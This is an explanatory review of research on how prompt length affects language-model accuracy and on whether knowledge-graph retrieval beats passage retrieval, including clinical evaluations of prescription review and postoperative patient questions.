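Longer prompts usually contain more distractors, and the relevant facts are harder to find in them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these effects from that of length itself. The researchers took short problems that models solve well, put the necessary information at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The tasks were adding up three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and writing code.

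In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy the information and the question word for word. When the input was 30,000 tokens long, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across the study, the reported losses range from 13.9% to 85%.

The researchers then replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces. In one example, a model had to work out x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but then concluded that it could not find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

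The strictest test masked the filler, so that the two open models computed their answers only from the information and the question, which were still 30,000 positions apart. The researchers could not do this with the closed models, so for those the table gives the results with spaces. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the short prompt:

| Model and filler | Adding numbers | School mathematics | Exam questions | Code |
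|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o, spaces | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet, spaces | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0, spaces | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

The masked prompts contain no distracting text, so Du and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training. During training, models see some distances between pieces of text much more often than others, and they may handle unfamiliar distances badly.

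The headline range therefore describes two small open models much better than the closed ones, most of whose losses were under 10%. The exception is Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model may often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. The Claude results also appear to contain misprints, since the paper calls the model 3.7 in one place and 3.5 in another, and the figures for adding numbers match those for code at every length.

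"Perfect retrieval" also overstates the evidence for the closed models, because the researchers didn't test whether those models could copy the information. None of the tasks used triples. Still, the masked results are strong evidence that input length alone can harm a small model's performance, even when the model has the right facts and no distractions.

### Tests on newer models

Models from 2026 handle much longer prompts, but most still lose accuracy as prompts grow. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. It combined each model's results into one score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode dropped 60.5%.

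These averages reflect both limits. When a prompt was too long for a model's window, the test program removed the middle, so some models lost points on facts they never received. But both scores also include the shorter lengths, so the drop at a million tokens is probably larger than the averages suggest.

The loss also depended on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the ranking for prompts up to 128,000 tokens, but its score for finding particular items in a text fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when longer prompts were included. Its score for learning from examples in the prompt stayed above 98. Using a graph pasted into the prompt is more like the first task, because the model has to find a few triples among thousands.

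Longer inputs seem to harm a model's ability to follow a chain of facts more than its ability to find a single one. In *LEAPS* (2026), whose models include Gemma 4 and Kimi-Linear, recall stayed fairly stable from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. State tracking, which requires following a long series of changes, declined steadily because missing one step spoils the result. The warfarin question has only three steps, but missing any of them would also spoil the answer.

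*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) similarly reports that models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several tasks at 128,000 tokens but failed as the researchers made the tasks harder. A model that can find one fact in a long prompt may therefore still be unable to combine several facts.

The closest test to reading a large graph is GraphWalks, in which a model searches outward from a point through links listed in the prompt. On prompts above 128,000 tokens, Claude Mythos Preview scores 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 61.5% and GPT-5.5 45.4%, according to the LLM Stats leaderboard *Graphwalks BFS >128k*. A database would do this search without error. The scores show that the task is hard for the models, but not how much of the difficulty comes from length, because they include no shorter prompts.

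Input length also affects decisions. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model whose output is limited to a fixed set of options, alongside the general-purpose models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On one collection of cases, Jev was right 93.5% of the time when case descriptions were 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, and 74.5% of the time when they were around 20,000. The longer cases in that collection may also be harder, but accuracy fell with length for all three models, including on tests that set the length at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

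All three used evidence from the middle of the prompt least, so the order of the triples may matter more in long prompts than it did in Canedo's short ones. A developer can start or end a long prompt with the triples most likely to matter.

Longer prompts can also lead to more hallucination. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that scores fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, though one model's score did not fall. Much of the loss came from answers about things that were not in the documents. The rate of such answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. In prescribing, the equivalent error would be confidently describing an allergy that is not in the patient's record.

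These controlled tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* gives some idea of how well current models handle long medical records. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 43.9% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 41.7%. The records are fragmented as well as long, so the low scores can't be attributed to length alone.

### Why 200 triples did no measurable harm

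Canedo at first seemed to find that removing every distractor makes answers worse. F1 was 0.591 with only the answer path in the prompt and 0.737 with 25 triples.

The three prompt sizes had used different questions. The experiment skipped a question at any size it could not properly fill, which left only 77 of the 125 questions at 25 triples. They were also easier, with 1.49 hops on average, compared with 2.11 for the full set. When Canedo compared the sizes on the 77 questions they had in common, the effect disappeared:

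| Facts in the prompt | Questions asked | F1, all questions asked | F1, same 77 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer path only | 125 | 0.591 | 0.752 |
| 25 triples | 77 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| 50 triples | 105 | 0.649 | 0.730 |

Canedo says the program skipped questions whose subgraphs were smaller than the target. That can't be the only reason questions were skipped, because the rule would have removed more questions at 50 triples than at 25, and the opposite happened. The program may also have skipped questions whose answer path alone took more than 25 triples. The matched comparison is sound either way.

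On the matched questions, going from the answer path alone to 25 triples changed F1 by −0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.075 to +0.029, so a moderate loss is still possible. In a separate experiment on all 125 questions, increasing the prompt from 50 to 200 triples changed F1 by +0.007, with a much narrower interval of −0.006 to +0.018. No experiment compared the answer path alone with 200 triples on the same questions.

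These results don't contradict the research on long prompts. Canedo's 200 triples took about 2,600 tokens, while the shortest filler in Du and colleagues' masking test was 3,750 tokens. Canedo's six models were also much stronger than the two in that test. The evidence suggests that a developer needn't worry about a few hundred triples written as short statements, but it doesn't show that the same is true of the 8,420 edges of a three-hop neighbourhood.

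### Writing the same facts in fewer tokens

The safest way to shorten a prompt is to write the same facts more compactly, because nothing is lost. In JSON-LD, much of the waste comes from repeated identifiers and brackets. The `@context` can define each of them once for the whole document. Here is the fact that Patient 17 takes warfarin, first with full identifiers and then in compact form:

```
{ "@id": "urn:example:patient17",
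  "urn:example:takes": [ { "@id": "urn:example:warfarin" } ] }

{ "@id": "ex:patient17", "takes": "ex:warfarin" }
```

For the second form to mean the same as the first, the `@context` needs an entry for `ex` and one for `takes`, which also tells software that the value is an entity and not just a word:

```
"ex": "urn:example:",
"takes": { "@id": "ex:takes", "@type": "@id" }
```

These lines take up the same number of tokens whether the document has four facts or 4,000, so the saving grows with the graph. Below its `@context`, compact JSON-LD can look almost the same as the structured JSON in Markowitz and colleagues' benchmark, so that format's 23 tokens per edge is a reasonable target. At that rate, the three-hop neighbourhood would take about 190,000 tokens instead of 568,000 and would stay below OpenAI's threshold for the higher price.

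The compact form works only if the short identifiers are readable. If the graph calls warfarin `ex:D0417`, the model also needs the name, and listing it separately uses up much of the saving. It is better to use the name in place of the code and have a program keep a table matching names to codes, so that it can restore the codes in the model's answer. The program must also distinguish entities that share a name, for instance by numbering two patients called Ana Silva.

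### Leaving facts out

Pruning removes seemingly irrelevant triples before they reach the model. Keeping only five edges per entity would reduce the three-hop neighbourhood from 8,420 edges to 155, or about 2,000 tokens as a list. But pruning can also remove part of the answer path. If each necessary triple is kept 95% of the time, independently of the others, a three-hop path remains intact only 86% of the time.

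Canedo concludes that developers should focus on getting the answer path into the prompt rather than on removing distractors. Since 200 triples did no measurable harm, there is little reason to prune below a few hundred. Pruning makes sense when the prompt would otherwise run to many thousands of tokens. Canedo didn't test a real retriever, so the right cut-off for a particular system is unknown.

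A program can reduce the input more safely when the question names both ends of the path. The warfarin question names Patient 17 and ibuprofen, so the program can collect the facts within two hops of the patient and one hop of the drug. With 20 new edges per entity, this gives 440 edges instead of 8,420 and still includes the whole answer path. This doesn't work for a question such as "Which painkiller can Patient 17 take?", which names only the starting point.

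### One hop at a time

Another way to keep prompts short is to split a question into steps and give each step its own prompt, containing only the facts for that step. In the warfarin case, the model would first list the drugs the patient takes, then identify which drug classes raise the bleeding risk of those drugs, and finally check whether ibuprofen belongs to any of those classes.

Canedo found that splitting a question into steps made the answers worse, even with perfect retrieval. A program took the steps from the known correct query, and each prompt contained exactly the right triples and the model's previous answer. F1 was 0.520, compared with 0.578 when the model had the full set of facts at once and 0.604 when it had the whole answer path without distractors.

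Canedo attributes this to the model losing sight of the whole problem. Errors that build up from one step to the next could have the same effect. If the first step leaves out warfarin, the later steps cannot recover it, whereas a model given all the facts might still find the connection. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes three steps correctly 73% of the time. Telling the models to follow the links one hop at a time within a single prompt also lowered F1 by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions with two to four hops.

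The method also needs a separate call to the model for each hop. Canedo's experiment isn't evidence against systems in which the model decides what to look up next, because the model in those systems can go back and correct a poor choice.

### Copying out the facts, or querying the graph

A model can also shorten its own prompt. Du and colleagues had the model copy the relevant information out of the long prompt, then answer from a new prompt containing only that copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so some of the gain was unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained at most 4 percentage points on a standard test of long prompts. The model still has to process the full prompt in the first call, so the method doesn't save money on input.

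Systems that work on a task over many steps can instead use compaction, replacing their accumulated text with a shorter version at regular intervals. *You don't need long context* reports that leading models lost little or no accuracy across a wide range of long tasks when their context was frequently compacted. But compaction can drop or change a fact. If the shorter version keeps the facts as triples, a program can check each one against the original graph, which is much harder with free text.

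Querying the graph avoids most of the problem. The database searches the 8,420 edges, and only its reply goes into the prompt. For the warfarin question, that reply is "warfarin" and "NSAID". The model that writes the query needs to know what kinds of relation exist, but there are far fewer of these than facts. The countries graph has 211 kinds of relation and 63,313 facts.

Querying the graph requires the developer to maintain a database and pay for at least one extra call to the model, and a badly written query can miss the path to the answer. A query can also return too much text. Requesting everything known about warfarin would return much the same text as pasting in its neighbourhood, so the query needs to select, count or limit the results before they reach the model.

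## Graph retrieval compared with passage retrieval

Many organisations have documents, such as clinic letters and drug guides, but no knowledge graph. Ordinary RAG can search these documents directly. It cuts them into passages, turns each passage and the question into vectors, and gives the language model the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Many GraphRAG systems start from the same documents but first use a language model to turn them into a graph. Benchmarks of complete systems test whether this extra step leads to better answers.

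### Curated graphs and graphs built from text

A curated graph such as PrimeKG can contain facts that the documents lack, while a graph that a model builds from the documents can contain at most what is already in them. Comparing a model-built graph with passage retrieval therefore tests two ways of finding the same information. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's invented graph gave the models facts they couldn't get elsewhere. Results with one kind of graph, good or poor, therefore don't show how well the other kind would work.

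Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, test these cases separately. Their nine set-ups for one biomedical dataset include one that searches descriptions of drugs, genes and diseases, one that uses only PrimeKG's curated relations, one that builds a graph from the descriptions, and one that combines the descriptions with the curated relations. They found that retrieving more did not improve the answers in proportion, so scoring only retrieval overstates the benefit of the more elaborate systems.

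### How HippoRAG2 works

HippoRAG2 is one of the stronger systems in these benchmarks. Suppose a hospital has a letter recording that Patient 17 takes Coumadin, and a drug guide with a passage about NSAIDs and warfarin.

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each passage and lists its facts as triples, such as (Patient 17, takes, Coumadin). It can miss a fact or get one wrong.
2. **Linking.** Each phrase in a triple becomes a point in the graph, and so does each passage. The program links phrases that share a triple, phrases with similar meanings, and passages to the phrases they contain. If it fails to link "Coumadin" to "warfarin", the path from the patient to the danger is broken. If it links two patients with similar names, the path can lead to the wrong record.
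3. **Search.** The program finds the points that best match the question, with some help from a language model, and spreads their scores along the links.
4. **Answering.** The highest-scoring passages go into the prompt as ordinary text.

The third step uses personalised PageRank, a variant of the method that Google developed to rank web pages:

score(v) = (1 − d) × start(v) + d × Σ score(u) / links(u)

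Here start(v) is how well point v matches the question. The sum covers every point u linked to v, and links(u) is the number of links u has. The value of d, between 0 and 1, sets how far the scores spread. The program repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The drug guide's passage can then rank highly for a question about Patient 17 even if it doesn't mention the patient.

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) call such systems text-centric because the graph only guides the search. A false triple can lead HippoRAG2 to the wrong passage, but the model still answers from the original wording. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) presents EffiRAG, another system that works this way. Microsoft's GraphRAG instead groups related entities into communities and has a model summarize each one. Its global method answers from these summaries, so an extraction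 error can pass through a summary into the answer.

### Facts lost or changed in extraction

*LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of GraphRAG's weak performance to poor graphs and describes two kinds of error. First, a model may extract a false triple, such as (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity) from the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity". Similarly, a note that Patient 17 no longer takes warfarin could become a triple stating that the patient takes it. Second, triples from different passages may be inconsistent, because the model reads one passage at a time and nothing reconciles what it extracts.

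Han and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to build graphs for two public question sets, Natural Questions, which mostly needs single facts, and HotpotQA, which needs several. Only about 66% of the answers' entities appeared in the graphs, and retrieval then lost nearly as many answers as extraction had. The retrieved triples contained the answer for 32% of Natural Questions and 39% of HotpotQA, compared with 87% and 89% for passages.

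The F1 scores, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, reflect this:

| Retrieval method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Triples only | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Triples with their source text | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Microsoft, local method | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Microsoft, global method | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| HippoRAG2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, models did better with triples than with text, but human annotators had already marked the relevant facts. Here, a model had to extract the facts and a program had to find the relevant ones.

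In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked extraction against triples that people had marked by hand on web pages with tables and lists of properties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both reached an F1 of 0.77 on pages without menus and adverts, from websites the models had seen no examples of. On whole pages, the best score was GPT-4o's 0.28, even with an automatic tool to strip out menus and adverts first. The tool raised Llama 3.1 70B's extraction score from 0.13 to 0.19, but it also removed content needed to answer questions. The same model answered 76% of questions correctly from the full pages and only 52% after cleaning.

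The researchers then tested whether adding triples to the page still helps a model answer questions. Hand-marked triples, which few developers will have, raised accuracy on whole pages from 86.3% to 90.5% for GPT-4o and from 75.9% to 83.8% for Llama 3.1 70B. Triples extracted by automatically written scripts raised accuracy on cleaned pages from 72.6% to 77.7% for Llama 3.2 3B but lowered it from 94.7% to 92.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model could already read the pages well, so errors in the triples probably outweighed the benefit of the extra structure.

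### GraphRAG-Bench

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, introduced GraphRAG-Bench to find out which tasks benefit from a graph. Its 4,076 questions cover American cancer treatment guidelines and lesser-known novels from before the twentieth century. They test four levels of task: retrieving a fact, reasoning over several facts, summarising, and creative writing based on the text, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article.

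GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in the main tests. The accuracy score is three-quarters factual agreement with a reference answer and one-quarter similarity of meaning, so it is not the percentage of correct answers. In the passage arm below, a second model reranked the retrieved passages by relevance:

| Task | Novels: passages | Novels: HippoRAG2 | Medical: passages | Medical: HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
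| Fact retrieval | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Summarising | 51.3 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 68.1 |

HippoRAG2 and passage retrieval scored nearly the same on simple facts. On complex reasoning, HippoRAG2 led by 10.5 points on the novels but only 3.3 on the guidelines, which are closer to what a hospital would use. Other graph systems did much worse. On medical facts, Microsoft's local method scored 38.6 and its global method 16.4.

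The benchmark's questions may favour graphs because they came from the triples of a graph that GPT-4.1 extracted from each collection. They therefore seldom cover facts that a model would miss during extraction, although a real user might ask about them.

Better retrieval does not fully explain HippoRAG2's lead. Evidence recall is the share of the necessary facts that the system retrieved, and context relevance measures how well the retrieved text matches the question. The scores for complex reasoning were:

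| Collection and system | Evidence recall | Context relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, passages | 64.5 | 82.1 | 42.9 |
| Novels, HippoRAG (older version) | 87.9 | 58.8 | 38.5 |
| Novels, HippoRAG2 | 69.8 | 85.8 | 53.4 |
| Medical, passages | 86.5 | 85.6 | 58.6 |
| Medical, HippoRAG2 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 62.0 |

On the novels, the older HippoRAG found the most evidence but gave the worst answers. On the guidelines, HippoRAG2 found less of the evidence than passage retrieval did, and the text it retrieved was less relevant, but its answers scored higher.

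The answers may have differed in style, because Xiang and colleagues kept each graph system's default way of generating them. In summaries of the novels, HippoRAG2 was more accurate than passage retrieval but covered only 71% of the required points, compared with 84%. Shorter answers would produce this pattern, because the accuracy score penalises extra statements. A prescriber might prefer the longer answer if one of the extra statements is a warning.

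Xiang and colleagues also conclude that passage retrieval gets worse as a collection grows, reporting that its reasoning score on the novels fell from 58.6 to 43.2. But 58.6 is its score on the medical guidelines. All four scores in the row containing 58.6 match the medical results, so they are probably there by mistake. Passage retrieval scored 42.9 in the main test on the novels, and measured from that score there would be no decline.

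### Prompt sizes and hidden costs

The systems also gave the model very different amounts of text. These are the average token counts for the novels:

| System | What the model receives | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | Passages | 879 |
| HippoRAG2 | Passages | 1,008 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | Text about entities and relations, with passages | 4,204 |
| Microsoft, local method | Tables of entities, relations, passages and summaries | 38,707 |
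| LightRAG | Passages and parts of the graph | 100,832 |
| Microsoft, global method | Community summaries | 331,375 |

The largest figures are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Xiang and colleagues put the global method's prompts at up to 40,000 tokens and LightRAG's at about 10,000. GPT-4o mini can take only 128,000 tokens at once, so the 331,375-token figure may be a total over several calls. Either way, these two systems use many times more text than passage retrieval, and input length alone can lower accuracy.

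Although HippoRAG2's prompts are short, it used more tokens overall than passage retrieval in Han and colleagues' test on long conversations. Both methods used 4.7 million tokens to generate answers, but HippoRAG2 used another 11.3 million while searching and 1.2 million to build the graph. It scored 0.525, compared with 0.511 for passage retrieval.

Building a graph can also take several times as many tokens as the documents contain. For one novel of about 56,000 tokens, HippoRAG2 used 330,000 and Microsoft's system used 655,000. A hospital would have to repeat some of this processing whenever its documents changed.

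Chen and colleagues reduced token use by 19% to 53% in their graph and agent systems. They listed all the relations between two entities on one line, removed duplicates and batched searches.

### Giving both methods the same amount of text

Han and colleagues tested how much of a graph's advantage comes from longer prompts. On MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles, Microsoft's local method retrieved 9,770 tokens on average and passage retrieval 3,631. They then let passage retrieval return about as much text as the graph system. Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the answers, and the table gives the percentage correct:

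| Retrieval method | All questions | Comparisons | Questions about time | No answer in the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 65.8 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 |
| Passages, matched length | 71.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 |
| Graph built by GPT-4o mini | 71.2 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 |
| Graph built by GPT-4o | 75.1 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 81.1 |

With matched lengths, the graph's overall lead shrank from 5.4 points to 0.2. It kept a clear advantage only on questions about time.

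A graph built by the stronger GPT-4o raised the overall score by another 4 points, so extraction quality matters. The improvement did not appear when the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers.

But accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.1% on questions for which the right response is that the articles don't contain the answer (last column). With the 8B model, Microsoft's global method got only 19% of these questions right, compared with 96% for passage retrieval. In a hospital, a system that makes this kind of error could invent a reason to approve a drug when the records don't settle the matter.

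The two methods also succeeded on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only with the graph and 11.6% only with passages. Giving Llama 3.1 70B the results of both searches raised its score by 6.4% over the better method alone, but made the prompt even longer.

### Search agents and larger models

A model that can search several times might follow a chain of facts without a graph. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 7B in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* With a single search, the best of five graph systems on each question set beat passage retrieval by an average of 0.5 points on simple questions and 27.2 on multi-hop ones. With two kinds of search agent, the average multi-hop lead was still 26.6 points. Repeated searching therefore closed little of the gap with the best graph systems, but more of the gap with the second-best.

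That lead is suspiciously large, and the graph systems may have searched a much smaller collection, where the right article is easier to find. The passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but Fan and colleagues don't say what the graphs were built from, and having a language model turn all of Wikipedia into a graph would be extremely expensive. When Han and colleagues used the same documents for both methods, HippoRAG2 led on HotpotQA by only 3 points of F1, compared with 27.7 points in Fan and colleagues' single-search test, which used a different metric.

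There is no clear evidence that larger models benefit less from graphs. Fan and colleagues report that the average lead of the graph systems fell from 7.8 to 7.2 points when they replaced the 7B model with a 32B one. But that average includes simple questions, and on the two multi-hop sets alone the lead rose from 14.4 to 14.8 points. On GraphRAG-Bench's medical questions, HippoRAG2's lead over passage retrieval grew from 1.0 point with Qwen2.5 3B to 4.8 points with the 14B version.

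None of these benchmarks used an answering model nearly as strong as the best models of December 2026. A model that strong might search well enough without a graph, or it might make better use of one.

GPT-5.4, the newest model in these studies, only judged summaries. Han and colleagues included it because early evidence for Microsoft's system relied on a language model's preferences, which can depend on the order of the summaries. When GPT-4o compared meeting summaries, it rated the global method's summaries more comprehensive than the passage-based ones 59% of the time in one order and never in the other. Order affected GPT-5.4 less, as it rated the global method's summaries more comprehensive 6% of the time in the first order and never in the second.

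### What else changes with the graph

When a benchmark compares complete systems, a difference in scores can't be credited to the graph's structure alone, because the systems differ in other ways too. In GraphRAG-Bench, passage retrieval used passages of 256 tokens, Microsoft's system used 1,000 and LightRAG used 1,200. The systems also differed in how they searched, whether they generated summaries and how they prompted the model.

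Such details can reverse a result. Zhuang and colleagues tested the same medical collection, also with GPT-4o mini, and found that passage retrieval scored 61.7% and HippoRAG2 60.8%. Xiang and colleagues found that HippoRAG2 did better on three of the four tasks. The two studies share some authors, but they used different vector models and scored the answers differently.

LinearRAG, Zhuang and colleagues' own system, builds its graph without extracting relations or using a language model. A small program finds the names in each passage and links them to the sentences and passages that mention them. On the multi-hop question set 2WikiMultiHopQA, LinearRAG reached 63.7%, compared with 59.9% for the best of the other graph systems and 43.0% for passage retrieval. Much of the benefit of a graph built from text may therefore come from connecting passages that mention the same thing, and named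 relations such as "takes" or "treats" may add little.

To test properly whether the advantage of graph retrieval comes from the facts in the graph, researchers would need to keep the documents, passage length, prompt and amount of retrieved text the same. They could then compare a normal graph with one without relation names and one with shuffled links. If the shuffled graph did as well as the normal one, the advantage would have to come from something else.

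## Evaluations in clinical care

In most of the experiments so far, a program marked the answers against a key. Several medical studies asked clinicians or pharmacists to judge what a model wrote. An expert can accept a correct answer in unexpected words and notice a dangerous omission. However, most of these studies test answers to questions, and the only study below that measured decisions about prescriptions did not use a knowledge graph.

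### Decisions about prescriptions

Chinese hospitals have pharmacists check a sample of past prescriptions for mistakes and decide whether each one is appropriate. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested whether a model could help with these decisions at a large teaching hospital. They used 213 outpatient prescriptions and Qwen3-14B, a small open model that ran on the hospital's own server.

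Two junior pharmacists each reviewed about half of the prescriptions unaided and the other half with the model's alerts. A panel of senior pharmacists, who had not seen the results, found 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate, mostly because the drug did not fit the diagnosis. The middle column shows how the model would have done by itself:

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone, with drug information | Pharmacist with model |
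|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught (of 62) | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Appropriate prescriptions passed (of 151) | 142 | 136 | 146 |
| Correct decisions | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

The pharmacists made better decisions with the model's help. They overrode 11 of its 77 alerts and were right in 10 of those 11 cases. Their average review time also fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the model spent on each prescription beforehand.

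Liu and colleagues took the added knowledge from the drugs' package inserts and split each insert into five fields: approved uses, dosage, contraindications, interactions, and precautions for groups such as children. A program looked up each drug by its hospital code and pasted the matching fields into the prompt. The fields form separate records, not a graph, because nothing links the entry for warfarin to the entry for ibuprofen. Every drug in the sample had an entry, so the exact lookup avoided one common source of error.

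The researchers ran the model on all 213 prescriptions with and without the inserts. Senior pharmacists counted as a hallucination any statement that contradicted the insert or established guidance. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and 10 (4.7%) with them. Errors about doses and approved uses fell from 26 to 2, but errors about drug interactions fell only from 16 to 8.

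Drug interactions may be harder for the model than doses because it has to combine information from several inserts, while a dose is usually stated in one. Most of the remaining interaction errors were in prescriptions for more than two drugs. A graph with explicit links between interacting drugs could let software check every pair, but the study did not test one.

The study also did not test whether the inserts improved the decisions. The pharmacists never worked with the plain model, which lacked the inserts, and the researchers did not score its decisions against the panel's. Hallucinations made up 42 of the 101 problems the plain model raised, compared with 10 of the 94 raised with the inserts. Fewer false warnings would probably help a busy pharmacist, but much of the improvement in decisions could have come from having any second reader.

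The sample also contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so although the study shows that the model sometimes invented interactions, it doesn't show whether the model would detect a real one. The model was also given each prescription without the patient's earlier medicines, allergies or test results. If a patient had received warfarin last month and was prescribed ibuprofen today, the system could not have detected the interaction.

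### Questions after surgery

*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, compared three systems built from the same collection of advice for patients recovering from surgery. One searched a graph made from the collection, another searched its text passages, and a hybrid searched both. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers.

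The clinical team wrote 250 questions, and three clinicians judged every answer without being told which system had produced it. An answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. The study tested answers, not decisions, although some questions required the system to tell the patient to get urgent help. The figures for routine questions follow from the reported totals:

| Questions answered correctly | Graph alone | Passages | Hybrid |
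|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care (200) | 99 | 197 | 199 |
| Emergencies (20) | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Outside the subject (30) | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| All (250) | 140 (56.0%) | 237 (94.8%) | 242 (96.8%) |

Prabha and colleagues mainly blame the graph's poor result on a mismatch between patients' words and the names in the graph. The question "can I have a bath?" did not match an entity called "shower restrictions", and an itchy scar did not match "wound pruritus", the medical term. They had built the graph with simple rules and not connected it to a standard medical vocabulary, which would supply many such synonyms. Passage search compares meanings, so it works better with everyday language.

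The graph also seems to have been a poor format for this kind of advice. It had only five types of relation, such as "managed with" and "contraindicated with". The system correctly answered nine of the ten questions about pain management but none of the ten about diet, where a useful answer has to combine several instructions. Its answers averaged 63 words, compared with 135 for passage retrieval, and clinicians rated them much less complete.

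Failed searches may not fully explain the gap in accuracy, however. The graph-only system also recovered about eight linked passages per question. On an automatic measure of how much of the necessary information each system retrieved, the graph scored 0.70, passages 0.80 and the hybrid 0.85. These differences are small compared with the gap in accuracy, so the model may sometimes have had the right text and still given a thin answer.

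The hybrid's lead of two percentage points over passage retrieval was not statistically significant. It came from five questions that only the hybrid answered correctly, while there were none that only passage retrieval answered correctly. If the two systems were equally good, each of the five would be like a coin toss. The chance that all five would favour the same system is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 ≈ 0.06

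The researchers compared three pairs of systems, so they multiplied the p-value by three. This gave 0.19, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only two of the five questions concerned patients' care.

The hybrid's design also made it less likely to lose to the passage system, because a fallback rule replaced its answer with a word-for-word copy of the passage system's answer when its own looked worse. This happened for 112 of the 250 questions. The hybrid also ran an extra search, so even a significant lead would not have shown that the graph was responsible. It took 10.7 seconds per question, compared with 4.6 for passage retrieval.

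The overall score was 96.8%, but results on emergencies were much weaker. Each system handled 12 of the 14 most serious cases correctly. Both the hybrid and passage retrieval missed a hot, swollen and painful leg, which can be a sign of a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. On less severe but still urgent problems, such as signs of a wound infection, they were right in only three of six cases. Prabha and colleagues recommend that fixed rules send patients with critical symptoms straight to emergency services, and that a clinician check every answer before a patient sees it.

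The 30 off-topic questions were about things like the weather and share prices, and the systems were supposed to decline them. All three systems used the same rules to recognise such questions, and the paper attributes the good results to these rules, not to the graph. But the shared rules cannot explain why passage retrieval declined three fewer questions than the others. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance.

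The paper also concludes that retrieval mattered more than the way it was done. The experiment can't support this, because all three systems used retrieval and Gemini 2.5 Flash wasn't tested without it. The experiment does show that one simple graph was a poor substitute for the text it came from.

### Admitting that the evidence is insufficient

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, tested DeepSeek-Flash on 80 questions with and without a knowledge graph about Chinese patent medicines, which are ready-made products based on traditional Chinese medicine. The researchers extracted facts about these medicines from 142 publications, checked them by hand and stored them in the graph, which has 19,671 links.

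Three specialists rated the answers without being told which version had written them. Accuracy rose from 2.02 to 3.05 out of 5 with the graph, and completeness from 2.42 to 3.11. The specialists also checked for statements without enough evidence, and reached a clear verdict on both answers for 78 of the questions. On those questions, 11 answers from the model alone contained at least one unsupported statement, and none of the answers with the graph did.

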